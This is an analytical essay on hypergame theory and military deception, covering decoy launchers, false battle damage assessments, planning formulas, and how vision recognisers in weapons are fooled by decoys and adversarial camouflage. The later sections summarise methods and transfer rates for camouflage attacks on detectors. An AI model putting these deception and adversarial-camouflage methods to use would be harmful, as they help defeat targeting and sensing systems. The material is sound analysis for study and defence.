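Keeping a secret through five ordinary encounters is worthwhile only if the important one that follows is worth more than six ordinary ones. Keeping it leads to heavy losses if the enemy is destroying launchers in the meantime.

Gharesifard and Cortés study a more gradual kind of learning, in which a player corrects its beliefs about the other side's preferences by watching what that side does. They call this swap learning. Suppose the attacker knows about decoys but thinks the deceiver always prefers to leave the launcher in the open, perhaps because a hidden launcher takes too long to fire. The table ranks the outcomes for the deceiver.

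| Rank for the deceiver | What the attacker believes | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Look closer, open | Strike, decoy |
| Second | Strike, open | Look closer, open |
| Third | Strike, decoy | Look closer, decoy |
| Worst | Look closer, decoy | Strike, open |

The attacker strikes, and the deceiver switches to the decoy. The attacker sees this and concludes that the deceiver prefers the decoy when facing a strike. It swaps the second and third entries in its list of the deceiver's preferences. It now expects a decoy if it strikes, so it looks closer instead. The list still has two pairs of outcomes in the wrong order, but the deceiver never has to choose between the outcomes in either pair, because they involve different moves by the attacker.

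If the players are rational, each swap reduces the mismatch between the list and the truth. But learning can stop early. *Hypergame Theory for Decentralized Resource Allocation in Multi-user Semantic Communications* (2024) applies swap learning to a transmitter and a receiver on a shared network, and finds that they can reach a point where neither has an incentive to change, even though some outcomes remain untried.

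A player can also learn from the other side's inaction. Gharesifard and Cortés note that an outcome may be an equilibrium of the hypergame without being one in a particular player's perceived game. Such an equilibrium is inconsistent, because that player expects the other side to move and the other side does not. An attacker who expects a hidden launcher to come out soon to fire, but waits for weeks without seeing it, should start to wonder whether it has misjudged the deceiver's preferences.

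Swap learning relies on the attacker seeing the other side's actions perfectly and believing those actions are rational. A deceiver can exploit that belief. In Gharesifard and Cortés's "stealthy" strategies, the deceiver makes only moves that fit the victim's view of the game until it reaches the deceptive move. It aims to stop the victim from taking some action by convincing the victim that the deceiver's response would leave the victim worse off.

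In the strike-or-look game, an attacker who looks closer at a launcher in the open gets 1, but would get 5 by striking it. A deceiver who wants to prevent this switch meets one strike with a decoy. An attacker who thinks one step ahead then expects a decoy whenever it strikes, and prefers the 1 from looking to the −1 from striking a decoy. The deceiver can go back to leaving its launcher in the open, even if it had only one decoy. This holds the attacker to 1, less than the 2 it could get by randomising. The deceiver has to know the attacker's preferences exactly, which is an assumption of the model that would not hold for a real commander.

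### When a destroyed decoy counts as a kill

This learning depends on accurate battle damage assessment, the attacker's judgment of what a strike destroyed. Suppose the attacker strikes a decoy, the decoy burns, and the assessors record a destroyed launcher. The attacker's real payoff is −1, but it records 5.

If this happens every time, the records show many strikes on launchers in the open, which is the equilibrium of the attacker's perceived game. The attacker never sees the deceiver switch to the decoy, so nothing surprises it and swap learning cannot correct its view of the game. The deceiver keeps gaining 3 per encounter for as long as the records stay wrong. Sasaki and Kijima's theorem does not protect the attacker, because a false kill leaves the attacker mistaken about the outcome itself. Economists call an equilibrium "self-confirming" when the players' beliefs may be wrong but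 nothing they observe contradicts them.

New information may strengthen the error. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) models players who "do not know that they do not know" and accept the information they receive without question. A force that treated its damage reports this way would take each false kill as further evidence that its recogniser works. If it later retrained the recogniser on those reports, the software would acquire the same error.

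This matters even if assessors are sometimes right. If they recognise a destroyed decoy with probability $h$, the attacker stays ignorant for $1/h$ strikes on average and so loses $3/h$ in total. That loss is 6 if they recognise every second decoy and 30 if they recognise one in ten. A decoy therefore has to look convincing both before and after the strike, and a few litres of fuel inside might help the deceiver more than a better coat of paint.

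An attacker that knows about decoys can still be deceived. Suppose the attacker estimates how common decoys are from its strike records, and its assessors record a share $m$ of destroyed decoys as launchers. If the deceiver uses decoys with probability $d$, only a fraction $d(1-m)$ of strikes are recorded as hitting decoys. The attacker keeps striking as long as this fraction is below one half, so the deceiver can raise $d$ to just under $1/(2(1-m))$, or to 1 if $m$ is above one half.

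| Share of destroyed decoys recorded as launchers | How often the deceiver can use decoys | Attacker's real average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 2 |
| 20 percent | 62.5 percent | 1.25 |
| 40 percent | 83 percent | 0 |
| More than 50 percent | Every time | −1 |

In the bottom row, an attacker that knows about decoys does no better than one that doesn't. The calculation assumes that the attacker learns only from its strikes and that the deceiver knows roughly how good the attacker's assessors are.

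Other evidence may still give the deception away. If the attacker believed the enemy had 50 launchers and has recorded 60 kills, something must be wrong. But an attacker with no decoys in its perceived game will look for an explanation within that game. It may decide that its first estimate was too low, or that the enemy is building launchers quickly, and either conclusion would lead it to send more munitions.

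The milk-crate decoy in Kosovo suggests how long such an error can last. Presumably the pilots did not recognise the wreck as a decoy, or they did but the next crew was not told. That crew may have taken the rebuilt decoy for a new target.

### Looking closer in order to learn

An attacker can protect itself with exploratory actions, which are not the best choice in its perceived game but might reveal that this perception is wrong. In the example, the exploratory action is looking closer. An attacker who has never heard of decoys will do this only if a standing rule requires it, because looking closer appears to yield a payoff of 1 instead of 5.

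Suppose the attacker's rule is to look closer at one labelled object in ten, chosen at random, and that a closer look always exposes a decoy. If there are no decoys, the rule lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.4 per encounter. If the deceiver uses decoys every time, the attacker makes nine wasted strikes on average before a check exposes one. If the attacker had no such rule and its assessors recorded every wreck as a launcher, it would never discover the decoys.

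An attacker who wrongly fears decoys needs no such rule, because it already looks closer three-quarters of the time, and each time it finds a real launcher. If half of the objects were decoys, the chance of finding no decoys in five looks would be about 3 percent, so after about seven encounters the attacker should doubt that the decoys exist. A bluff like the false invoices therefore tends to stop working, while an attacker who doesn't know about decoys can stay unaware of them because it doesn't look closer.

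A player's checks on its beliefs have to be unpredictable. In *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2025), the victim learns by varying its own actions and observing the results. A deceiver that knows the pattern of these variations builds it into its own actions to steer what the victim learns without the victim noticing.

The same could happen to an attacker that always checks the first of every ten objects. The deceiver leaves a real launcher in the open in the first position and shows decoys in the other nine. The attacker averages $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, but it finds a real launcher at every check and so has reason to believe that the labelled objects are real.

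## How far should a planner rely on the enemy's mistake?

A deceiver who thinks the enemy misunderstands the game can exploit the mistake or play the equilibrium mix, which is safe but gains nothing from the mistake. Exploiting it is the better bet unless the probability that the enemy has caught on exceeds a threshold, which depends on what the deceiver stands to gain and lose. In *Using Hypergames to Increase Planned Payoff and Reduce Risk*, Vane and Lehner (2002) describe a way to compare the two options using the planner's assessment of the opponent's intent and unpredictability.

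### Payoffs and beliefs in one table

The hypergame normal form adds the planner's beliefs about the enemy to an ordinary payoff table. Filling it in for the strike-or-look game, with the deceiver as the planner, takes four steps.

1. **Payoffs.** The planner writes down the full game, with every option that either side has.
2. **Ways of reasoning.** The planner lists the kinds of enemy it might face and how often each would choose each option. One row is always for an enemy who plays the equilibrium of the full game.
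3. **Weights.** The planner gives each kind of enemy a probability. The probabilities add up to 1, and the equilibrium row gets whatever the others leave over.
4. **Summary belief.** The planner multiplies each row by its weight and adds up the columns.

Suppose, with invented weights, that the planner is 70 percent sure the attacker has never heard of decoys. The payoffs are the deceiver's.

| | Weight | Attacker strikes at once | Attacker looks closer |
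|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of decoys | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker plays the equilibrium | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Summary belief** | | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| **Payoff with launcher in the open** | | −5 | −1 |
| **Payoff with decoy on show** | | 1 | −3 |

Kovach and colleagues see an advantage in keeping every option in the table, even one the planner expects the enemy never to use. In a normal form of the fall of France, the column for an attack through the Ardennes would stay, with a zero above it. But the form records one side's view, so it still omits any option the planner has never imagined.

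The planner then compares four candidate strategies:

- The equilibrium mix shows the decoy half the time and gives the deceiver −2 whatever the attacker does.
- "Modelling opponent" is the best response to the summary belief. Here that means always using the decoy, for an expected payoff of $0.775 - 3 \times 0.225 = 0.1$.
- "Pick subgame" is the equilibrium strategy for the smaller game that the planner thinks the enemy is playing. An attacker who only ever strikes gives the deceiver no reason to randomise, so this is also the decoy every time.
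- "Weighted subgame" blends the smaller game's strategy with the equilibrium mix according to the weights, and uses the decoy 85 percent of the time.

### The fear of being outguessed

The summary belief may be wrong, and an enemy who has worked out the plan will choose the best reply to it. Vane's measure, the hypergame expected utility, allows for this:

$$\text{HEU} = EU - (EU - G)\,g.$$

$EU$ is the strategy's expected payoff if the planner's belief is right, $G$ is its payoff if the enemy outguesses the planner, and $g$, the fear of being outguessed, is the planner's estimate of the chance that the enemy does so.

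Take a planner who has no doubt that the attacker was unaware of decoys and fears only that it has since found out. Always using the decoy gives 1 if the attacker is fooled and −3 if it looks closer, so the hypergame expected utility is $1 - 4g$. The equilibrium mix gives −2 for any $g$. The decoy is therefore the better bet until $g$ passes 0.75. With the 70 percent weight in the table, $EU$ is only 0.1 and the limit falls to 0.68. In general, a strategy beats an equilibrium mix that secures $V$ as long as

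$$g < \frac{EU - V}{EU - G}.$$

The limit is high here because the deceiver can gain 3 by relying on the mistake and lose only 1. If a closer look at the decoy led to the loss of a whole battery, worth −12 to the deceiver, the equilibrium mix would use the decoy less often and guarantee only about −3.6, and the limit would fall to 0.35.

The weighted subgame is never the best choice in this example. It blends two strategies, always using the decoy and playing the equilibrium mix, so its hypergame expected utility always lies between theirs. Kovach and colleagues report that it is dominated in general, and that playing the subgame's equilibrium is best only for a short range of $g$. That range is very short in a rock-paper-scissors example from Trencsenyi and colleagues, where the planner thinks the opponent may be unable to play scissors. With their weights, always playing paper is best until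 $g$ reaches 0.196, and the subgame's equilibrium (paper two-thirds of the time, scissors one-third) is best from there until 0.201. After that, choosing all three equally often is best.

A receiver can use the same method. *Planning for Terrorist-Caused Emergencies* (Vane, 2005) describes a fire in a shopping mall that may be bait for an ambush on the firefighters. Vane's table has five responses, four enemy tactics and five kinds of enemy, from a lone actor to a cell that expects to be caught. With his initial weights, the expected payoff is −2.24 for sending the firefighters straight in and −2.10 for a cautious approach with police and a SWAT team. The worst case is also less severe for the cautious approach, at −3 compared with −5, so it is better at every level of $g$.

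Vane then adds mall guards and cameras that make an ambush seem less likely. Going straight in now has the higher expected payoff, −1.98 against −2.01, but a fear of about 1.5 percent cancels this lead. In this example the planner's choice depends almost entirely on the worst case, and careful work on the weights matters little.

Vane also adjusts $g$ for how many things have to go right. A robust plan has several ways to succeed, so he counts a $g$ of 0.2 as 0.04. For a brittle plan, he counts it as 0.36. His figures fit the curves $g^2$ for robust plans and $1-(1-g)^2$ for brittle ones. If these curves applied to the decoy, a robust version would be worth using until $g$ reached 0.87, and one that depended on exact timing only until 0.5. Vane offers no evidence for the curves.

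### What "fully effective" leaves out

The normal form also sorts strategies by comparing them with the equilibrium mix. A fully effective strategy beats the mix if the planner's beliefs are right and does at least as well as the mix if the enemy plays the equilibrium. A partially effective strategy beats the mix if the beliefs are right but does worse than the mix if the enemy plays the equilibrium. An ineffective strategy doesn't beat the mix even if the beliefs are right.

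For an example of each, suppose the deceiver has a third option, keeping the launcher loaded right beside the decoy. If the attacker strikes the decoy, the launcher fires back at once and the deceiver gets 2. If the attacker looks closer, it finds the launcher, which has no time to escape, and the deceiver gets −6.

| Strategy | If the beliefs are right | Against an equilibrium enemy | If outguessed | Class |
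|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | −2 | −2 | −2 | Baseline |
| Always use the decoy | 0.1 | −2 | −3 | Fully effective |
| Decoy with launcher beside it | 0.2 | −4 | −6 | Partially effective |
| Always in the open | −4.1 | −2 | −5 | Ineffective |

A "fully effective" plan is less safe than it sounds. Always using the decoy qualifies because an attacker playing the equilibrium still strikes a quarter of the time, but an attacker who has worked out the plan never strikes, and the deceiver then gets −3. Against an equilibrium enemy, every option in the equilibrium mix has the same expected payoff as the mix itself, so the test for full effectiveness does not measure how predictable a plan is. The hypergame expected utility does account for predictability. It favours the launcher beside the decoy only if $g$ is below about 3 percent, although that option has the highest expected payoff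 in the table.

### Changing the payoffs that the enemy sees

So far the planner has taken the enemy's mistake as given, but a deceiver can also create one. Poston's (2015) master's thesis at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology, *Generation of Strategies for Environmental Deception in Two-Player Normal-Form Games*, studies a deceiver who, before either side moves, alters the payoff table that the other side sees. He calls this environmental deception because it falsifies the state of the world rather than the deceiver's choice of action. One of his examples is an aircraft that releases flares or chaff so that a missile's seeker mistakes its position.

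In Poston's games, each side has three options. The deceiver's payoff is the share of its systems that still work after the attack, and the attacker's is the share it knocks out. The real payoffs never change, so the deceiver gains only if the false payoff table leads the attacker to choose differently. A limit on the total change to the table represents the deceiver's resources, such as the number of flares on board.

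The main difficulty is what Poston calls "knife edges", places where a tiny change in the payoff table produces a large change in how the players behave. The strike-or-look game has one. Suppose the deceiver spreads a rumour that its decoys contain scarce radios, so the attacker believes that hitting one is worth something. The attacker calculates its equilibrium strategy from this false table, and the deceiver, who knows this, always uses the decoy.

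| What the attacker thinks hitting a decoy is worth | How often it strikes | Deceiver's real payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the truth) | 25 percent | −2 |
| 1 | 33 percent | −1.67 |
| Just under 3 | Nearly 50 percent | Nearly −1 |
| Just over 3 | Always | 1 |

At 3, striking a decoy looks as good to the attacker as inspecting it, so the attacker has no reason to inspect it. The deceiver gains more from the last small effort needed to reach this threshold than from all the effort before it. A planner with limited resources should therefore either pass the threshold or commit few resources. But finding the threshold requires exact knowledge of the attacker's payoffs, which Poston assumes the deceiver has.

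Poston developed four algorithms for choosing the changes. One needs little information, works on any game and is the baseline for judging the others. He also derived formulas that give the deceptive table directly for three-option games in which each side randomises between two of its options. The gain in his tests depended on the type of game and on how much change he allowed, so a planner has to match the algorithm to the situation.

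The attacker in Poston's thesis does not suspect that anyone has altered the table. In *Deception in Game Theory*, a thesis from the same institute a year later, Davis (2016) surveyed the field and found that few studies counted the cost of a deception and none measured the risk that an opponent who knew about it would counter it. Davis therefore scores each possible false table on benefit, cost and risk. He uses a search algorithm to find the efficient ones, meaning those that no other table can beat on one score without doing worse on another. A planner still has to choose among them, but can see how much benefit they would lose, or how much cost they would add, by reducing the risk.

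Davis tried this on a game built from an air combat simulator, in which each side has seven options. He found seven efficient solutions, many of which carried no risk by his measure. A deception is free of risk if the victim could do nothing about it after finding out, or could find out only by deliberately choosing an option that looks bad. A field with minefield signs and no mines meets the second condition, because the enemy would have to walk in to check. The rumour about radios meets neither, since the attacker strikes the decoys and can search the wreckage.

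But a victim who sometimes explores, like the attacker who looks closer at one object in ten, would discover some of these "zero-risk" deceptions too. The zero-risk rating holds only if the victim always does what seems best.

All seven solutions also changed at least 94 of the 98 payoffs. A deceiver could hardly plant 94 separate false beliefs, although a single false belief can affect many payoffs. An enemy who overestimates a missile's range, for instance, will misjudge every outcome that involves the missile. Davis describes ways to reduce the number of changes. Modelers might build a more realistic model by starting from the falsehoods a deceiver can stage and working out which payoffs each one would alter.

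### Where the numbers come from

Vane calls the probabilities in his example notional and tells planners to update them as reports arrive. The belief weights are easier to estimate, because the enemy's past behaviour is evidence about them. An attacker who plays the equilibrium would strike three times in a row only once in 64 cases, so three straight strikes cut the weight on that type of attacker from 30 percent to under 1 percent.

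The fear of being outguessed is harder to estimate, since the enemy may still learn about the decoy, however it has behaved so far. *Foureye* (2021), a study of deception against long-running computer intrusions, reports that earlier hypergame work set this kind of uncertainty to a constant. *Foureye* instead estimates each side's uncertainty from how long that side has watched its opponent and which strategy it has chosen.

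For decoys, a planner can estimate $g$ from the enemy's damage assessment. If the enemy's assessors recognise one destroyed decoy in five, $g$ is about 0.2 after a strike, well below the limit of 0.75. It stays at 0.2 as long as the strikes continue, because an attacker who had found out earlier would have started to look more closely. This reasoning fails if the attacker hides what it knows and keeps hitting decoys until a more important target appears.

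An error in $g$ matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the limit. A planner who puts $g$ at 0.2 when it is really 0.6 makes the same choice as one who knows the true value, but a planner who puts it at 0.5 when it is 0.9 gets −2.6 on average instead of −2. Errors in the weights also matter fairly little in this example, since halving the weight on the unaware attacker lowers the limit only from 0.68 to 0.51. Excessive caution can do more harm. Playing the equilibrium mix against an attacker who is certain to be fooled loses 3, while relying on a mistake that the attacker no longer makes loses 1.

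It is less clear that the method improves decisions in practice. Trencsenyi and colleagues found that early work with the normal form dealt only with past or hypothetical conflicts. They reviewed 49 studies in which hypergames guide an agent's choices, of which 11 draw on the normal form and two more combine it with the older kind of hypergame. *Hypergame Models for Cyber Defense in a Purple Team Setting* (Whitney, 2025) built hypergames with empirical data on cyberattacks and followed an attack through its stages. The ordinary Nash equilibrium did just as well as the strategies from the normal form at every stage. The modelled attackers may have made few mistakes worth exploiting, or the beliefs about them may have been too rough to exploit the mistakes they made.

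## Who is deceived when a machine does the recognising?

A recogniser has nothing to gain or lose from a strike, so a decoy that it mislabels deceives the people who rely on its labels. The damage depends on how the labels are used. A person may interpret the label, a weapon may strike every object the software labels, or the attacker may decide in advance how many labels to check.

### A sensor for a person to interpret

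In the strike-or-look game, the attacker scores 5 for striking a real launcher and −1 for striking a decoy, while a closer look scores 1 on a launcher and 3 on a decoy. If the recogniser gives launchers and decoys the same label, the label doesn't help a person tell them apart. The person should then strike one labelled object in four, and the attacker averages 2, the same as without the software.

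The confidence score may help. Suppose, with invented figures, that the score is low for 60 percent of decoys but only 10 percent of real launchers. A person who strikes targets with high scores and looks closer at those with low scores averages 4.6 against launchers in the open and 1.4 against decoys. A deceiver who noticed this habit would use the decoy every time. The person would do better by also looking closer at a random 62 percent of the targets with high scores, which gives an average of 2.4 whatever the deceiver does.

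The deceiver's best reply is to use decoys 69 percent of the time instead of 50. Many decoys can now be spotted, so the deceiver has to use them more often to leave the person with an even chance that a high score means a real launcher.

*Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* (Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen, 2026) builds a similar model for computer networks. An intruder reads the output of detectors that sometimes flag real machines as decoys and sometimes miss decoys. The paper measures the "value of deception" by comparing the game with an otherwise identical one without decoys. In the strike-or-look game, a deceiver loses 5 without decoys and 2 with them, so the value of deception is 3. It falls to 2.6 when the score reveals some decoys.

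This arrangement protects the attacker better against decoys than against camouflage. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, unmanned systems will alert their operators only when they find a target they have been trained to find, so people will spend more time checking the software's output than its input. An operator can look at a decoy that the software has labelled as a target and reject it, but gets no alert if the software misses a launcher under a net.

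### A weapon that strikes every label

If a weapon strikes every labelled object, a deceiver who knows this uses the decoy every time and holds the attacker to a payoff of −1. The deceiver no longer has to guess what the other side will choose, so it faces a planning problem rather than a game in the usual sense.

*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) models this case mathematically. A deceiver moves while an adversary watches and forms beliefs by a fixed mechanism. The adversary "has no goal", and the deceiver's reward depends partly on what the adversary believes. In the main example, robbers try to reach one of three banks while the police try to work out which. The robbers' reward is positive if the police are wrong when the robbers arrive and negative if they are right. The robbers can therefore do better by starting towards another bank and turning late.

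They accept that this is less general than a two-player game, but it lets a deceiver who knows the mechanism calculate its best plan exactly. They list three things the deceiver may not know: what the adversary currently believes, how those beliefs change, and how they affect the deceiver's reward. For a recogniser, these correspond roughly to the current score, the software that computes it, and the action a label triggers. Against the weapon above, the deceiver needs to know only that its decoy gets the label and that the label triggers a strike.

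*Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (2024) describes a radio version. A jammer uses a deep-learning classifier to detect transmissions and jams any it detects, so decoy transmissions make it waste energy. If the jammer tried to tell decoys from real messages, the deceiver might have to randomise the decoys or make them more convincing.

The weapon's owner may or may not be mistaken about the game. An owner who has never considered decoys is mistaken, while one who knows about them may accept the loss because there is no second drone to send. Both get a payoff of −1, but only the first owner's problem is a lack of information. The second needs more drones.

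### A rule that the owner sets in advance

An owner who expects decoys can build a better rule into the software. Suppose the rule picks three-quarters of labelled objects at random for a closer look and strikes the rest. The attacker's average payoff is then 2 whether it faces a launcher in the open or a decoy, so the deceiver gains nothing by learning the rule, as long as it cannot predict which objects the software will check.

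| What the attacker does with labelled objects | Average against a launcher in the open | Average against a decoy | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes all of them | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Strikes high scores, looks closer at low ones | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Looks closer at three in four | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks closer at all low scores and 62 percent of high ones | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The guarantees in the rows that use the score hold only if the decoys are as poor as the owner thinks. If the deceiver improves them until only 10 percent get a low score, the guarantee in the bottom row falls from 2.4 to 1.6, and the guarantee for striking all high scores from 1.4 to −0.6. Looking closer at three in four still guarantees 2, because that rule ignores the score. An owner who doesn't know how good the enemy's decoys are may therefore prefer that rule.

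Checking takes drones and time. An attacker that can check only half of the labelled objects can guarantee an average of 1, and one that can check only a quarter can guarantee 0. A fixed rule also can't exploit a deceiver that turns out to have no decoys.

In a leader–follower game, one side commits first and the other responds. In the model by Shahin and colleagues, the deceiver commits to its decoys and the intruder responds. The calculation above reverses these roles, but the average is the same here because one side's gain is the other's loss.

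### A wrong label is not always a wrong game

Terms from the hypergame literature offer one way to sort a recogniser's errors, but the pairings in the table are an interpretation, not a published result.

| What the deceiver does | What the software reports | Closest hypergame idea |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflages a launcher | Nothing | An omitted element |
| Sets up a decoy | A launcher that isn't there | An added element |
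| Disguises a launcher as a truck | A truck | A distorted element |
| Uses an object unlike any in the training data | Nothing, or the wrong known label | Strategic surprise |
| Any of these, if the software can decline to classify | "Unknown" | A weak form of knowing that one may be deceived |

The pairings are loose because the elements of a hypergame are players, options and preferences, while a label describes one object. An attacker who knows how often its recogniser mistakes decoys for launchers can receive a false label and still understand the game correctly. An attacker who receives the same label but has never considered that the defender might use decoys is wrong about the game itself.

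Many recognisers can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so they may mislabel an object that is "out of distribution", meaning unlike any in the training data. A commander usually notices a strategic surprise when it happens, but the software may report the unfamiliar object as a familiar vehicle.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a mild version of this problem with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. When a network had no training images of any vehicle from within 45 degrees of the test angle, it identified 22.4 percent correctly, against 2.5 percent for guessing. Shaya then added images from the test angle for most types but not for a few. This lowered accuracy on those few to 9.0 percent, and the network assigned most of their images to types it had seen from that angle. The test was mild because the missing types were still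 among the labels the network could choose, whereas a wholly new vehicle would have no correct label.

Military vehicles may be unfamiliar to software trained on civilian pictures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) attributes the continuing difficulty of recognising military vehicles to reliance on public datasets and ready-made models. It tests eight detectors on a new European military dataset of aerial and ground-level images.

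Designers can let the software decline to classify an object when its score is low, much as a commander with a doubtful report may wait for another one. But a weapon with a threshold of 0.8 treats scores of 0.81 and 0.99 alike unless its rule distinguishes them. In the table of rules, using the score to decide when to look closer raises the guaranteed average from −1 to 1.4.

Declining to classify an object is still a weak form of awareness. A low score shows that an image fits the training examples badly, which fog can cause as easily as an enemy. Good decoys get high scores, so declining helps least against the most effective deception. If nobody checks the objects that the software declines, the crew of a real launcher can keep it from being recognised just by making it look odd.

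### What the software looks at

People and software can use different evidence to reach the same label. Shaya tested this with MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles on which modern networks score about 99 percent. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing, so the ground evidently differed enough between vehicle types to help identify them.

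This doesn't prove that a network relies on the ground when the vehicle is also in the image, and a network given only the vehicle scored 98.5 percent. Shaya provides better evidence by training networks on the 40 civilian vehicles in two simple settings and testing them in three cluttered ones. With whole images, accuracy was 96.8 percent in the familiar settings and 22.8 percent in the new ones. Networks given only the vehicle reached 30.8 percent in the new settings, so the ground had misled the others.

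Shaya also tested a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. In the new settings, it scored only 16.8 percent with whole images and 26.1 percent with the vehicle alone. It did better than the ordinary network on the blanked-out images, which suggests that it had learned even more about the ground.

Nobody was trying to deceive the software in these tests, but they suggest that a vehicle on unfamiliar ground may be hard for a recogniser to identify even without camouflage, and that a decoy's surroundings may matter as much as its shape. A deceiver who judges a decoy by how it looks to a person could easily miss this.

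### How much does camouflage hurt, and can training repair it?

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 images of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on 303 real images of seven of these types under branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline. They measured performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, locates them badly or mislabels them.

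The score was 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. Branches lowered it the most (to 54.1), followed by nets (60.4) and multi-spectral camouflage (75.4). Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible in these close-up pictures, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart, so the camouflage worked mainly as a disguise. The same nets might hide a vehicle altogether from a drone at long range.

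Stein and colleagues then used an AI image editor to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. With a quarter of the training data made this way, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering 44 percent of the loss, and the score on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall. Adding plain black bars to the training pictures also raised the score on camouflaged vehicles, to 62.6, so part of the improvement came from practice with partly hidden vehicles.

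The edited pictures helped only when the editing model had learned what the camouflage looked like. For multi-spectral camouflage, they lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers adjusted the editing model with 14 examples, the score rose to 76.5. It reached 79.8 when half the training data was synthetic, although that mixture gave a lower score for camouflage overall.

In hypergame terms, the owner adds the enemy's options to its own view of the game before encountering them. This works for familiar coverings such as nets and branches, but much less well for one the editor has rarely seen. The study used one detector and a small set of test images, and it did not test decoys.

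### Can the deceiver rehearse against a copy?

A deceiver may be able to rehearse on the enemy's software, which it can't do with an enemy commander. If it captures a weapon with the recogniser inside, it can try out decoys and paint until it knows which ones work. The stealthy deceiver in Gharesifard and Cortés's model had to know its victim's preferences exactly. A deceiver with a copy of a recogniser could learn how a given picture affects the label it assigns.

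A deceiver without a copy of the enemy's model has to test on its best guess at that model, as the U.S. Naval Institute article points out. The value of that guess depends on whether a pattern that fools one recogniser also fools another. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tested this by altering the vehicles in ordinary photographs. They designed the camouflage against one detector and then ran other detectors on the altered pictures. The table gives average precision out of 100, where a lower score means more successful camouflage.

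| Detector tested | Unaltered vehicles | Camouflage designed against Faster R-CNN | Camouflage designed against ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
| ViTDet | 91.4 | 40.0 | 15.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 88.3 | 30.2 | 34.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 39.6 |

Camouflage worked best against the detector it was designed for, but it still removed more than half of the score on every other detector. A deceiver with only a good guess about which detector the enemy uses would therefore keep most of the effect. These results came from digital edits. In a small physical test, Fang and colleagues projected the patterns onto 3D-printed models, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped.

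Camouflage transferred much less well in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), which deals with self-driving cars. Its patterns shift where the detector locates a vehicle rather than hiding it. On a detector other than the one they were made for, the best of them shifted the detected position by only 0.13 metres. It may be easier to make an unknown recogniser miss something than to make it commit one particular error. If so, patterns that exploit a recogniser's quirks would be less useful for decoys, which need one particular label. A decoy that copies the shape and heat of a launcher doesn't depend on such quirks.

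Attacks succeed less often in physical tests than in digital ones. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model vehicle succeeded in 66 to 73 percent of attempts against three groups of detectors. The rates were lower than in simulation mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

Light, weather and distance matter too. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares two earlier patterns in five conditions. A detector's average score was 89.6 for the plain vehicle, 86.5 with one pattern and 63.5 with the other. In one condition, the vehicle was slightly easier to detect with the weaker pattern than with none. At long range the detector has less information to work with, but the fine detail that the pattern relies on is also lost.

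None of these scores is the probability that a weapon will miss a vehicle, so a planner can't use them directly in a game model. A drone takes many pictures as it approaches, and camouflage that prevents recognition in most of them may still fail to protect the vehicle.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, small changes can make a model mislabel an object that a person would still classify correctly. Fang and colleagues asked people which of three camouflage methods, including their own, best matched the surroundings. People chose theirs in 53 percent of cases when it imitated the vehicle's immediate background and in 85 percent when it imitated something typical of the scene. The study doesn't show whether people would have overlooked the vehicles.

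### Identical copies and identical errors

If ten commanders see the same decoy and each independently has an even chance of being fooled, the chance that all ten are fooled is 1 in 1,024, and any who see through it can warn the others. Ten weapons running the same software on the same picture all give the same answer, so if the software has an even chance of being fooled, the chance that all ten are fooled is 1 in 2. On average, five are fooled in both cases, but the deceiver can expect much longer runs of success against the software.

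A second check by the same software also adds no protection. A decoy that gets past one check 40 percent of the time gets past two independent checks 16 percent of the time, but it still gets past two identical checks 40 percent of the time. Gerwehr and Glenn's advice to use a different kind of sensor therefore applies to software as well.

In practice the copies do not receive identical images, because they approach from different directions and heights. In Shaya's results, networks identified 57 percent of vehicles when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest one in their training data, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. A decoy that fools a weapon from one angle may fail from another, so a deceiver who rehearses on a captured copy should test the decoy from many angles.

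Identical software also lets the attacker recover quickly. If engineers find the error, one update can correct it in every weapon, whereas commanders must each learn about a new decoy or believe a report about it. The deceiver's advantage may therefore last a long time and then end for all the weapons at the same time.

Until it is updated, a recogniser that does not learn in the field is an attractive target for deception. In *Defensive Deception in a Hypergame*, Dixit, Cho and colleagues modelled an intruder and the defender of a computer network, with and without learning. They found deception more useful when uncertainty was high and the players did not learn. Learning helped the defender, who was using deception, more than it helped the intruder.

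### Is a classifier a player at all?

A critic could object that none of this is a hypergame, because a perceived game, as Trencsenyi and colleagues define it, includes each player's preferences. A classifier has labels and scores, but it doesn't prefer a destroyed launcher to a wasted munition.

The objection is right about the classifier, but the player in the models above is the attacker who owns it. When a person interprets the label, the label is part of the attacker's evidence. When the label triggers a strike or a random check, the software carries out the attacker's strategy. In game theory, a strategy is a plan that specifies what to do in each situation, and it needs no preferences of its own.

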